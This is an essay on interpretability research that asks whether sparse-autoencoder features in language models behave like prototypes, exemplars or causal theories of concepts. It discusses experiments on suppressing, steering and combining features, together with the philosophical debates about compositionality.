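Suppose 5 percent of patients have the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. If high blood pressure is ten times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, and headache is twice as common, a patient with both has odds of 20 to 19, or a probability of 51 percent. A feature could compute the log of these odds by using the log ratios as its link weights. The ratios depend only on frequencies, so a network could do the same computation if it had learned how often the symptoms and the disease occur together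 but nothing about which causes which.

A network that learned only associations would also pass the suppression test. Texts about preeclampsia mention pregnancy, high blood pressure and visual disturbances, so a network could learn a preeclampsia feature that links them, much as Rogers and McClelland's network learned to group wings with feathers. If researchers suppressed that feature, the associations between abdominal pain and gallbladder disease would remain, and the network would produce a question about appetite.

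Lindsey and colleagues' other medical examples are less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain helped activate features for the symptoms of meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis in her case. A reasoner who explains away would treat meningitis as even less likely. However, the two conditions share symptoms such as a stiff neck, so these features may represent the symptoms more than the rival disease. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model produced a question about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from blocked blood flow to the heart, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

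### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with their largest transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

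They also compared the effects of the same interventions on the original model and on the version the graphs describe. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than single steps.

Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show that information came from an earlier token without showing why the model drew on that token. When the model had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, B, to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The same gap matters for causal knowledge. If a prompt explains that one invented symptom causes another, the model may use attention to look up which is the cause, and the graph could leave out that lookup.

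### Tests of causal direction

Suppressing a blood-pressure feature is not like lowering the patient's blood pressure. It deprives the model of evidence, so the preeclampsia features should weaken whether the model has causal knowledge or only associations. To test what the model knows about interventions in the world, researchers need to describe one in the prompt. The preeclampsia features should then change as follows from their level on the original prompt:

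| New information about blood pressure | With causal knowledge | With association alone |
|---|---|---|
| The reading was a mistake, and her blood pressure is normal | Fall | Fall |
| A drug has just brought her blood pressure down to normal | Little change | Fall |

A model might get this right from reports of treated patients, so an invented case would be a stricter test. The earlier pair of texts about an animal with thick blood and a slow heart would work, because the two texts differ only in which property causes the other.

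Features for thick blood and a slow heart should be active in both versions. Researchers could copy parts of the network's activity from one version into the other and see which parts reverse the model's answer about whether thinning the blood speeds up the heart. If copying one feature's activation were enough, that feature would represent the causal direction. If copying the same feature also reversed answers about invented machines, it would be a good candidate for a feature that represents causation in general. If the answer reversed only when researchers copied the attention patterns, the information would be in how the model connects the words. If they had to copy whole hidden states, features would probably be the wrong units for describing this knowledge.

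That experiment concerns knowledge from the prompt. To study knowledge from training, researchers could train two small models, one on each version, and compare the links between their blood and heart features. If the difference predicted each model's answers about unfamiliar treatments, that would support the claim that links mirror causal relations.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether concept vectors capture the direction of relations among 101 mathematical structures. The structures are related by inclusion. For example, every tree is a graph, but not every graph is a tree. Gangloff made a vector for each concept by averaging a model's hidden states over texts about it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. The vectors reflected how close two structures were in the network of inclusions, but not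 which included the other. Word statistics from the texts captured closeness at least as well.

The models did have information about direction. A classifier that Gangloff trained on their hidden states could tell whether an object was an instance of a structure, while the same method failed on word statistics. A vector built instead from questions about particular objects also captured some of this asymmetry. The same comparison would work with causes and effects, although inclusion is not causation and these vectors are not SAE features. The result also suggests that researchers may miss causal direction because of how they extracted a feature, even if the model represents that direction.

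### What removing a feature changes

If a feature worked like a fixed list of associated properties, removing it should change the output in much the same way every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a feature shifts the model's logits in a consistent direction across prompts. Logits are the scores for every possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. The researchers removed one SAE feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B, on up to 64 prompts that activated it, and compared the directions of the resulting changes.

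They chose features with two kinds of role. Value-like features help the model to recall facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. (One of the four tasks used to find pointer-like features, translation, also draws on stored knowledge.)

Of the 239 pointer-like selections, only three had effects that mostly pointed in a single direction, which makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits. The features still mattered in a task where the model had to learn which label went with certain trigger words. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at an average of 93.6 percent.

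Value-like features also rarely had a consistent direction. Across three types of autoencoder, only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data to analyse had one. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the autoencoder, had effects confined mainly to a few directions. Most of the rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

The effect of a country feature depends on what else the model is processing. This counts against the idea that the feature contains a fixed list of properties and adds them to the output whenever it is active, and it means that much of the relevant information must be in later layers. But a network of associations would also be sensitive to context, so the result doesn't show that the links hold causal knowledge. The experiments also covered only one layer of one small model.

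Suppressing features one at a time can miss their joint effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features in a small Qwen model, with labels concerning philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three left the sentence structure but replaced the content with placeholders. Random changes that distorted the hidden states by the same amount rarely did this. A feature may therefore be one of several that support a model's causal answers, even if suppressing it alone leaves those answers unchanged.

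### What raising a feature produces

Strengthening a feature might make a model write about more typical members of a category, write about more extreme ones, or repeat the same few words. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a model that completed "My favorite drink is" with alcoholic drinks switched to coffee when the researchers strengthened a coffee feature. This shows that the feature can make the model write about coffee, but not which kinds of coffee it makes more likely.

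Some features detect a subject but can't make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect a pattern in the input from features that produce a recognisable effect in the output. One feature in the paper scored 0.8 for detecting its subject, exposure, and 0 for producing it. Steering it led the model to write about children eating more breakfast foods. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between how well a feature could be labelled and how well it steered in ordinary autoencoders. An unsuccessful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a feature detects.

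Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as steering gets stronger. They analysed a simplified language model and a steering direction equal to the average hidden state for texts about a concept minus the average for other texts. In this model, a word's probability after steering is proportional to

original probability × rα

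where α is an exponent, the steering strength, and r is how many times more probable the word is in texts about the concept than in other texts. (When there are several texts of each kind, r uses geometric averages.) In ordinary notation the last factor is r^α.

Suppose only three words are possible. In other texts, "the" has a probability of 90 percent, "wings" 9.9 percent and "plumage" 0.1 percent. In texts about birds, the figures are 50, 45 and 5 percent. Steering from an ordinary text towards birds then gives:

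| Steering strength | "the" | "wings" | "plumage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 42% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 93% |

At a steering strength of 1, the output matches ordinary writing about birds. At higher strengths, it exaggerates, overusing the word that best distinguishes bird texts from others, and eventually the model would write little except "plumage". Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed on eleven language models that most words' probabilities rise and then fall as steering strength increases. However, their steering directions are differences between averages, and SAE features may behave less regularly.

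Experiments on real models often show a similar rise and fall in whole responses. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most personality traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence fell steadily. But in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), stronger steering towards a particular type of question kept increasing the match with that type, although high strengths still made the writing less fluent.

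Stronger steering can also produce behavior that the feature's label doesn't suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the AI-disclaimer feature while asking the Qwen model about its identity. Without steering, 87.5 percent of its answers contained a disclaimer. At a moderate steering strength, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimers instead of the disclaimers becoming more emphatic, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. When the researchers steered a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B in the negative direction, the model's answers shifted to a collective "we" and stayed coherent.

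Standard checks for loops and abnormal length can miss a drop in the variety of words to a third of its usual level. Without a measure of variety, researchers could mistake repetition for a stronger expression of the concept.

None of these studies measured whether steering produces more typical members of a category, and counting the birds a model names would be misleading. Suppose that after "In the garden I saw a", the model gives "robin" a probability of 2 percent and "cassowary" 0.01 percent. A bird feature that made every bird ten times more probable would raise these to 20 and 0.1 percent. The count of robins would rise much more than the count of cassowaries, but only because "robin" was already more probable.

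Researchers should therefore look at how steering changes the ratio between the two birds, which starts at 200 to 1. If mild steering raised it, and did the same for other pairs of typical and atypical birds with equally common names, the feature would favour typical members, as a prototype theorist would expect. If the ratio stayed the same, the feature would seem to promote birds in general. If it fell while the text remained coherent and varied, the feature might favour unusual or exaggerated birds. But an exemplar theorist could explain a bias towards typical birds equally well, as with typicality ratings.

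## Whether features combine as concepts do

Steering usually changes one feature at a time, but most thoughts combine several concepts. Someone who knows what pets are and what fish are can understand "pet fish" the first time they hear it. Philosophers have used this ability to argue that concepts can't be prototypes, and interpretability researchers can use it to test features.

### The argument from pet fish

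The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore defended the argument in *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996) and later work. It has four steps:

1. People can form an unlimited number of complex concepts, such as YELLOW SHOVEL, from a limited stock of simple ones.
2. They can do this only if concepts are compositional, meaning that the parts of a complex concept and their arrangement fix its content.
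3. Prototypes are not compositional. A goldfish matches the prototype of a pet fish well, but it is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a cod.
4. So concepts are not prototypes.

Fodor and Lepore aim the same argument at exemplars.

The third step would fail if a rule let us calculate how typical a goldfish is as a pet fish from how typical it is as a pet and as a fish. The obvious candidate comes from fuzzy logic, which treats membership as a matter of degree. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) explains that the standard rules of fuzzy logic never give a combination a higher score than either part. If a goldfish scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, it can score at most 0.4 as a pet fish, which is too low.

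No other rule that uses only the two scores will work either. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, retell an example by the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is as good an example of one as of the other, so any such rule must make it an equally good example of a "round circle" and a "round square", when it is actually a much better "round square". A prototype theorist therefore has to combine the contents of the prototypes rather than the scores.

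### Replies from combined categories

The psychologist James Hampton replies in *Compositionality and Concepts* (2017) that people's judgements show they do combine contents. In one experiment, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which were sports that are also games, or games that are also sports. They included 54 percent of the sports they had said were not games, and 25 percent of the games they had said were not sports. The opposite inconsistency, leaving out an activity they had put in both categories, occurred only 11 percent of the time, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

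When two prototypes are combined by pooling their properties, the result can include things that one of the original concepts excludes. Suppose an activity needs two of three typical properties to count as a sport, and two of another three to count as a game. The combined prototype has all six properties, and four are enough to match it. An activity with three sport properties and one game property then counts as a sport that is also a game, even though it doesn't count as a game.

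But pooling doesn't explain everything. Hampton found that pet birds lose some properties of pets, such as being cuddly, and some of birds, such as flying south in winter. They also gain properties that neither category has, such as living in cages. Hampton and Jönsson concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional. They propose that the parts of a complex concept, their arrangement and general knowledge together determine its content. People could still form endless new concepts this way, but two people with the same concepts of pets and fish might form different concepts of pet fish because they know different things.

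A small invented example shows why losing properties matters. Describe each animal by four numbers, for living in a home, being cuddly, swimming and being good to eat. Let "pet" and a dog both be (1, 1, 0, 0), "fish" and a cod both be (0, 0, 1, 1), and a goldfish be (1, 0, 1, 0). The cosine similarities are:

| Animal | "Pet" | "Fish" | Sum of the two | Sum without "cuddly" and "good to eat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
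| Goldfish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Cod | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Adding the vectors for "pet" and "fish" makes a goldfish a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish, but it makes a dog and a cod equally good examples of a pet fish. The goldfish is a better example than either only when the combination drops the two properties that pet fish lack. *A Compositional Explanation of the Pet Fish Phenomenon* (2015) reproduces the goldfish pattern with a rule that can drop properties, which treats "pet" as an operation that transforms the vector for "fish" instead of as a second vector to add.

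Another reply accepts Fodor and Lepore's conclusion but denies that it makes prototypes unimportant. People may have a prototype of fish even if the concept of a fish is something else. Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that Fodor accepts this possibility. In the terms introduced earlier, the prototype would belong to the conception, not the concept. The concept PET FISH could then be compositional even though people's idea of a typical pet fish is not.

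Pet fish are also a problem for exemplar theories. *Contextualizing concepts using a mathematical generalization of the quantum formalism* (2013) points out that a guppy is unlikely to be among the first pets or the first fish that come to mind, so it should seem a poor example of both. An exemplar theorist could answer that people compare the guppy with pet fish they remember. But people can also imagine examples of combinations that have no members to remember. When Hampton asked people to imagine a bird that is also a kitchen utensil, one drew a woodpecker trained to whisk eggs.

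The theory-theory explains the new properties better. For example, pet birds live in cages because birds fly away and owners want to keep them. But nobody has stated rules for combining two small theories into one, an objection that *Contextualizing concepts* credits to Hampton. Hampton and Jönsson's own account has the same gap, because the general knowledge they appeal to is largely what theory-theorists say concepts contain.

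### Adding adjectives to a noun

If a network's features combined in the simplest way, "yellow shovel" would activate all the features that "shovel" does, plus some for yellow. Bolik and colleagues, whose typicality tests came up earlier, checked this with 200 nouns, each with five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. The models read "This is a shovel.", then "This is a yellow shovel.", and so on up to five adjectives. Each time, the researchers recorded which features were active on the noun. They then calculated

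loss = features active on the bare noun but not in the longer phrase ÷ features active on the bare noun

If "shovel" alone activates 60 features and 24 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the loss is 40 percent. Newly active features don't affect the figure.

The loss was typically between 20 and 60 percent. It was smaller in early layers, and with one adjective it levelled off at around 50 percent in later layers. Increasing the number of adjectives to five added roughly 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually caused a larger loss than any later one.

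Some loss is unavoidable in the TopK autoencoders used for GPT-2, because the number of active features is fixed and each new feature must displace an old one. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) notes that even the small changes in score caused by rewording a text can alter which features are selected. The autoencoders for the Gemma models have no such limit, but they lost features too.

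Bolik and colleagues showed with a toy model that autoencoders can preserve features when two things combine. They built artificial hidden states by adding known directions, each present with 20 percent probability, and trained autoencoders on the results. They then presented two directions separately and together. In a version with 50 dimensions and up to 100 directions, the features active on the sum mostly matched those active on either direction alone, with an overlap usually between 0.8 and 1. Narrow autoencoders lost some of the expected features, but sufficiently wide ones lost very few. The result held in a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 directions.

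The toy hidden states were sums by design, whereas a language model processes "yellow" and "shovel" through many layers that do more than add. So the toy model makes it less likely that autoencoders in general cause the losses, but it doesn't show what the language models do differently.

### Where the lost features went

A feature missing at one layer might have been active at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's autoencoder to the hidden states of the layers before it. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the features missing in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The figure was about 40 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 80 percent in Mistral 7B. These numbers are rough, since an autoencoder trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another.

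Among the lost features in the small Gemma model that had been active earlier, about 80 percent had scores near zero on the noun before the threshold was applied, and few had strongly negative ones. The adjective had apparently not pushed them down, and they were no longer present. Mistral was the main exception, with strongly negative scores for nearly all of these features.

Interference between overlapping directions could switch features off by accident. To test how much this might explain, Bolik and colleagues added mixtures of up to 2,000 randomly chosen feature directions to the noun's hidden state. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused losses as large as the real ones in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, whereas the real losses grew with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, even mixtures with negative weights caused large losses, although the real losses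 were similar across all the models. They conclude that interference may contribute but is not enough. The test is fairly crude because each mixture was as long as the original hidden state and was unrelated to any adjective. Adding the average change that "yellow" makes to other nouns would be more realistic.

Absorption is another possible explanation, because a specific feature for yellow shovels might replace the general one. The Gemma autoencoders were trained with the Matryoshka method, which reduces absorption, yet their losses followed broadly the same pattern as the others'. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because the other autoencoders were trained on other language models. It would be fairer to compare autoencoders trained with and without the Matryoshka method on the same model.

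### What the losses mean

Features may depend on context in the way human conceptions do. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025), which tests language models on combined concepts, calls redness a cancelled property of a peeled apple, so a network that kept a redness feature active on "peeled apple" would be making a mistake. But yellow paint changes very little about a shovel, and it is hard to see how it could cancel half of the shovel's properties. Bolik and colleagues relied on intuition to decide what should survive. Researchers could instead ask people which properties of a shovel still hold for a yellow shovel, a toy shovel and a broken shovel, and check whether the features that switch off are the ones for the cancelled properties.

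They would also need to know how many features any extra words would switch off. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, put irrelevant sentences before requests, such as a sentence about an office window before a request about concert tickets. This changed which features were active on the same target words more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. Features active on "shovel" might partly depend on what comes directly before it. That would explain why the first adjective switches off the most features, since it separates the noun from "a".

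A second possibility is that the autoencoder misses the network's real units. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that a standard autoencoder can't build "Starbucks" out of features for stars and coffee, because adding the two directions only indicates that both are present. It needs a separate Starbucks feature. Their version can also add a direction for the pair:

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂d₁₂

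Here z₁ and z₂ are the activations of the two features, d₁ and d₂ are their directions, and d₁₂ is the direction for the combination. The formula leaves out a constant and the terms for combinations of three features. The new features were about 8 percent better on average for identifying a text's topic. But the reconstruction error stayed about the same, so standard autoencoders may not be missing much of the hidden state.

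Features also vary between training runs, which is harder to explain if they are the network's own units. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in five models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important features recurred when training started from a different random seed, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all features. The low recurrence came largely from one dominant direction in the hidden states. With that direction removed, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 recurred. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features respond more often to spelling, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones respond more often to broader meanings. Repeating the adjective experiment with only stable features would show whether the losses are mostly among unstable ones.

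In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found that features' effects on a model's output combine quite simply. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and tried to predict the results by adding up each feature's individual effect. In one grammar task with Mistral 7B, this left about 2 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 12 percent when they replaced the features with random mixtures of the same directions. Features gave better predictions than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. Individual effects predicted the results of steering with several features less reliably, and including pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. These experiments suggest that features are better units than an arbitrary choice of directions, but they start with features that are already active,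 so they don't explain why an adjective changes which features are active.

I think the most plausible explanation for much of the loss is the third possibility, that a set of active features is the wrong thing to compare with a concept.

The loss figure, like the overlap measure in the typicality tests, ignores how strongly each feature activates and counts many features that have nothing to do with shovels. Suppose "shovel" activates 40 features at a strength of 10 and 20 at a strength of 0.5. If an adjective switches off the 20 weak ones, 33 percent of the features are lost but only 2.4 percent of the total activation. Bolik and colleagues report how low the scores of lost features fell, but not how strong those features had been.

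The losses also don't show that features aren't compositional in Fodor and Lepore's sense. Compositionality requires the parts and their arrangement to determine the content of the whole, and a rule can meet that requirement even if it switches some features off, as the operation for "pet" does in the goldfish example. The test is whether one rule works across many phrases, including new ones.

### A pet-fish test for features

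A researcher could run the goldfish comparison on real features. They would first choose features that affect what the model writes about pets and fish, and that recur across several autoencoders. They would then record each feature's score on "pet", "fish", "pet fish" and the names of various animals, before the threshold is applied so that weak responses still count. The cosine similarity between an animal's list of scores and a phrase's list would measure how close the two are.

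If the network only adds "pet" to "fish", a goldfish should be no closer to "pet fish" than a dog or a cod is. Supporters of the prototype, exemplar and theory-theory accounts would all expect the goldfish to be closer, so finding that it is would not by itself favour any of the three. If the features instead work as symbols, with typicality stored elsewhere, the fish feature should respond about equally to a goldfish and a cod.

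Harder cases could separate the three theories:

| Case | Prototype | Exemplars | Theory-theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented fish almost identical to a pufferfish, an unusual pet | Not very close to "pet fish" | Close | Close if it can live in a tank |
| An invented fish that looks like a goldfish but can't survive outside the deep sea | Fairly close | Fairly close | Not close |
| The phrase "guard fish", which has no familiar members | Pools properties of guards and fish | No clear pattern | Adds properties that would help a fish guard something |

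A prototype theorist could explain the second case by giving heavy weight to living in the deep sea. To rule this out, the researcher could describe two fish that live there, one because its body needs the pressure and the other because its prey lives there. Only the second could live in a tank, so a theory-theorist would expect it to be closer to "pet fish". The third case is less decisive, because Hampton and Jönsson also allow general knowledge to add properties.

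To test compositionality itself, the researcher could use phrases such as "pet bird" and "farm fish" to fit a rule that predicts the strengths for a phrase from the strengths for its words, and then test the rule on "pet fish". Hampton's data provide a rough standard for comparison, since a property's importance to each of two categories predicted its importance to their combination with a correlation of about 0.8, close to the ratings' reliability of 0.85.

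## Positions on which theory fits, and what depends on the answer

Two people could agree about what activates a bird feature and what removing it does, but still disagree about whether it is a prototype. They may mean different things by "prototype" or "concept". Philosophers were having this argument in the 1980s about much smaller networks.

### Churchland on prototypes and explanation

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that networks represent categories by prototypes. In a 1989 book, he discussed a network that had learned to tell the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. Training had divided the space of its hidden states into a region for mines and a region for rocks, each containing an area for typical echoes. Churchland took these areas to be the network's prototypes.

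In *On the Nature of Explanation*, reprinted in 1995, Churchland applies the idea to explanation. He argues that understanding why something happened means recognising it as a case of a familiar type, which means activating a prototype. For example, a mechanic who hears an engine knocking and thinks of a worn bearing has activated a prototype that also includes what wears bearings out and how to replace them. If this is right, causal understanding itself consists of activating prototypes, so the theory-theory is not a rival to prototype theory.

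Such prototypes contain much more than Rosch's typical properties, though. To support explanations, a prototype of the invented animal with thick blood and a slow heartbeat would have to record which of the two causes the other. It would contain what theory-theorists think a concept contains, so the two sides mostly disagree about what to call it.

It is also unclear whether the sonar network stores prototypes. *Visual and Non-Visual Analysis in Archaeology* points out that a trained network may seem to store the typical stone knife of some period, although it stores only connection weights. Churchland could reply that a prototype is a hidden state the network can produce, not something it stores. But the sonar network classifies echoes as mines or rocks using weighted sums of its hidden units' activations, and these sums need not be highest for the typical case. The hidden states for typical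 echoes can therefore cluster together without the network comparing new echoes with that cluster.

Fodor and Lepore had a different objection, about meaning. Churchland wanted to say that two networks have similar concepts if their prototypes occupy similar positions. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) treat this as an attempt to save the theory of meaning in case nobody can say when two meanings are the same. They object that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning, an argument that goes back to a 1992 book. Two networks put robins in similar positions only if their dimensions match, for example if the first dimension stands for size in both. Someone then has to explain what makes both dimensions stand for size.

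Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed getting around the problem by comparing distances instead of positions. Suppose that in one network the distance between the hidden states for a robin and a penguin is 3, for a robin and a bat 5, and for a penguin and a bat 6. In another network with more units, the distances are 6, 10 and 12. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, which can be calculated without matching up the networks' dimensions.

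However, a spoon, a fork and a hammer could also be 3, 5 and 6 units apart. Using hundreds of items makes a coincidence less likely, but the researcher still gives both networks the same inputs to decide which distances to compare. So the method works partly because both networks respond to the same things in the world, a relation that distances between hidden states leave out.

### Buckner on abstraction, and Lopes's reply

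Cameron Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that deep image networks can move from particular examples to general categories and back. He starts from two old problems. John Locke thought that people have a general idea of a triangle, but no single triangle can be both equilateral and lopsided. George Berkeley and David Hume thought that people instead reason about particular triangles that stand in for the rest, but this doesn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

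Buckner's answer to Locke's problem depends on two operations in convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Filters detect a pattern, such as a vertical edge, at many positions in the image. Pooling units then pass on the largest response from a group of neighbouring filters. If an edge on the left produces responses of 5, 0 and 0, and the same edge further right produces 0, 5 and 0, the pooling unit outputs 5 both times. After many such layers, a chair seen from the front can be closer in the network's representational space to the same chair seen from behind than to a table seen from the front. The category is then a region of that space rather than a single triangle or chair with incompatible properties.

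The same kind of processing can run roughly in reverse. Researchers have built networks that generate pictures of new chairs, including ones halfway between two known designs. Pooling discards some information, but Buckner cites evidence that details such as an object's position are easier to read from the deepest layers than from the raw image.

This doesn't clearly reconcile prototype theory with exemplar theory. For Buckner, an exemplar is a particular chair someone perceives or imagines. For Medin and Schaffer, it is a chair someone remembers, and a network can generate a plausible chair without having stored any. Buckner's regions also differ from prototypes, which are averages. Either psychological model could sort chairs within the space Buckner describes.

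Buckner's claim is also limited to how an individual thinker groups things, and doesn't cover concepts that people share and can apply correctly or incorrectly. The mechanism is specific to image networks, and most language models have no pooling layers of this kind. The argument would need a different mechanism to apply to their features.

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, objects that no amount of similarity is enough to form a concept. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. To say what those respects are, we need the concepts of red and triangle. Lopes argues that a network can only compare an input with earlier inputs, which it grouped by their similarity to still earlier ones, and so on without end. Lopes takes this argument from the philosopher Edmund Husserl and also finds it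 in Fodor. Lopes proposes solving the problem by adding a symbolic system that can represent identity, negation and quantities such as "all" and "some".

The regress is less of a threat if a network can respond to a respect in which things are similar, such as colour, without first representing it. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 1) for the red triangle, (1, 0) for the red square and (0, 1) for the green triangle. A feature with weights (1, 0) is active on both red shapes and inactive on the green one. Training set those weights, much as a manufacturer sets up a kitchen scale to compare things by weight. The scale needs no concept of weight to do this. But Lopes could fairly answer that this explains only how the feature sorts shapes, not why it stands for "red" rather than, say, "red or orange".

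### Vectors that can carry any theory

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, propose that concepts are vectors, or lists of numbers, and that vectors can meet the requirements of each rival theory. Typicality is easy to represent, since the vector for a robin can lie closer to the vector for a bird than the vector for a penguin does. Exemplars can be several points in the same space. Theories are harder to represent, because the vectors must distinguish "fire causes smoke" from "smoke causes fire".

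One solution is to bind each thing to its role by multiplying their two vectors number by number. Suppose the role of cause is (1, −1, 1, 1) and fire is (1, 1, −1, 1). Their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the product by the role again gives (1, 1, −1, 1), which is fire. To store the claim that fire causes smoke, one adds the product for cause and fire to the product for effect and smoke. Multiplying this sum by the role of cause then gives fire plus some noise, which is usually harmless if the vectors have thousands of numbers.

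Piantadosi and colleagues think vectors get their meaning from what a system does with them. A computer can represent a fraction as a pair of whole numbers. The 1 in (1, 2) is the numerator because of the rule for adding pairs, which turns (1, 2) and (1, 3) into (5, 6), not because of anything in the pair itself. Similarly, a vector could represent a cause because of how the rest of the system uses it.

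Vectors are too flexible a format to be evidence for any of the theories. Piantadosi and colleagues note that even grids of cells that switch on and off by simple rules can carry out any computation. If vectors can encode prototypes, exemplars and theories, finding vectors in a network doesn't tell us which of them it has learned.

Piantadosi and colleagues' argument answers the claim that networks can't have theories because all they have is numbers. But the evidence for different abilities comes from different systems. Language models learn vectors that place similar things close together, while systems built for binding often use random vectors, which are nearly at right angles. With random vectors, a robin would be no closer to a penguin than to a bridge. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared vector. They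 leave open whether language models have learned such an arrangement.

### Different structures for different theories

Otsuka matches types of theory to types of mathematics:

| Structure | What it describes | Closest theory of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Which categories include which | Classical theory |
| Metric space | How far apart items are | Prototype and exemplar theories |
| Function, often a curved surface | Which combinations of properties can occur | Some aspects of the theory-theory |
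| Group of transformations | What stays the same when an object moves or changes | No single psychological theory |

In a lattice, any two categories have a narrowest category that covers both. For robins and penguins, that might be "bird". A group is a set of changes, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. Someone who recognises a face from any angle has a representation that stays the same when the face rotates, and may have another that tracks which way the face is turned.

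One network can have all four structures, so this classification does not sort networks into separate types. Researchers might find that every text that activates a network's robin feature also activates its bird feature, and that the bird feature weakens with distance from some point, responds only to possible combinations of properties, and responds equally to a robin facing left and one facing right. The classification also cannot be used to choose between prototype and exemplar accounts, because both need a metric space.

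Otsuka is agnostic about whether human minds work like networks, and does not tie any structure to a particular use. A lattice can support predictions, and a similarity space can summarise data. But Otsuka warns that the model that best summarises the data may not predict best. Likewise, the autoencoder that reconstructs hidden states most accurately may not have the features that best predict what the network will do.

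### Dropping, splitting or combining concepts

In *Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". Machery thinks they use it for the knowledge about a category that comes to mind by default in almost any situation. But for many categories people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, which differ in what they contain and how people use them. These can conflict, as when someone treats a tomato as a vegetable in the kitchen and as a fruit in a biology lesson.

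Daniel Weiskopf accepts the variety but keeps the word "concept", holding that there are several kinds of concept. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique defend a hybrid view, in which a single concept combines different kinds of information that are integrated in memory. The tomato example can support their view. People who notice the conflict usually try to resolve it, which suggests that the two pieces of information were already connected, since beliefs about separate things, such as gold and water, don't need to be reconciled.

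There is some evidence that the brain uses more than one kind of representation. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reports signs of both prototypes and exemplars in tests given while people were learning a task, but only of prototypes in the final test. Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, attributes some of the disagreement between theories to differences in method. Evidence for prototypes mostly comes from quick sorting, which shows what happens when a concept is active. Evidence for theories mostly comes from stories and explanations, which show whether someone has the concept at all. Research on neural networks is similarly divided, with some studies recording a feature's activation on one word and others asking a model questions, for example about raccoons.

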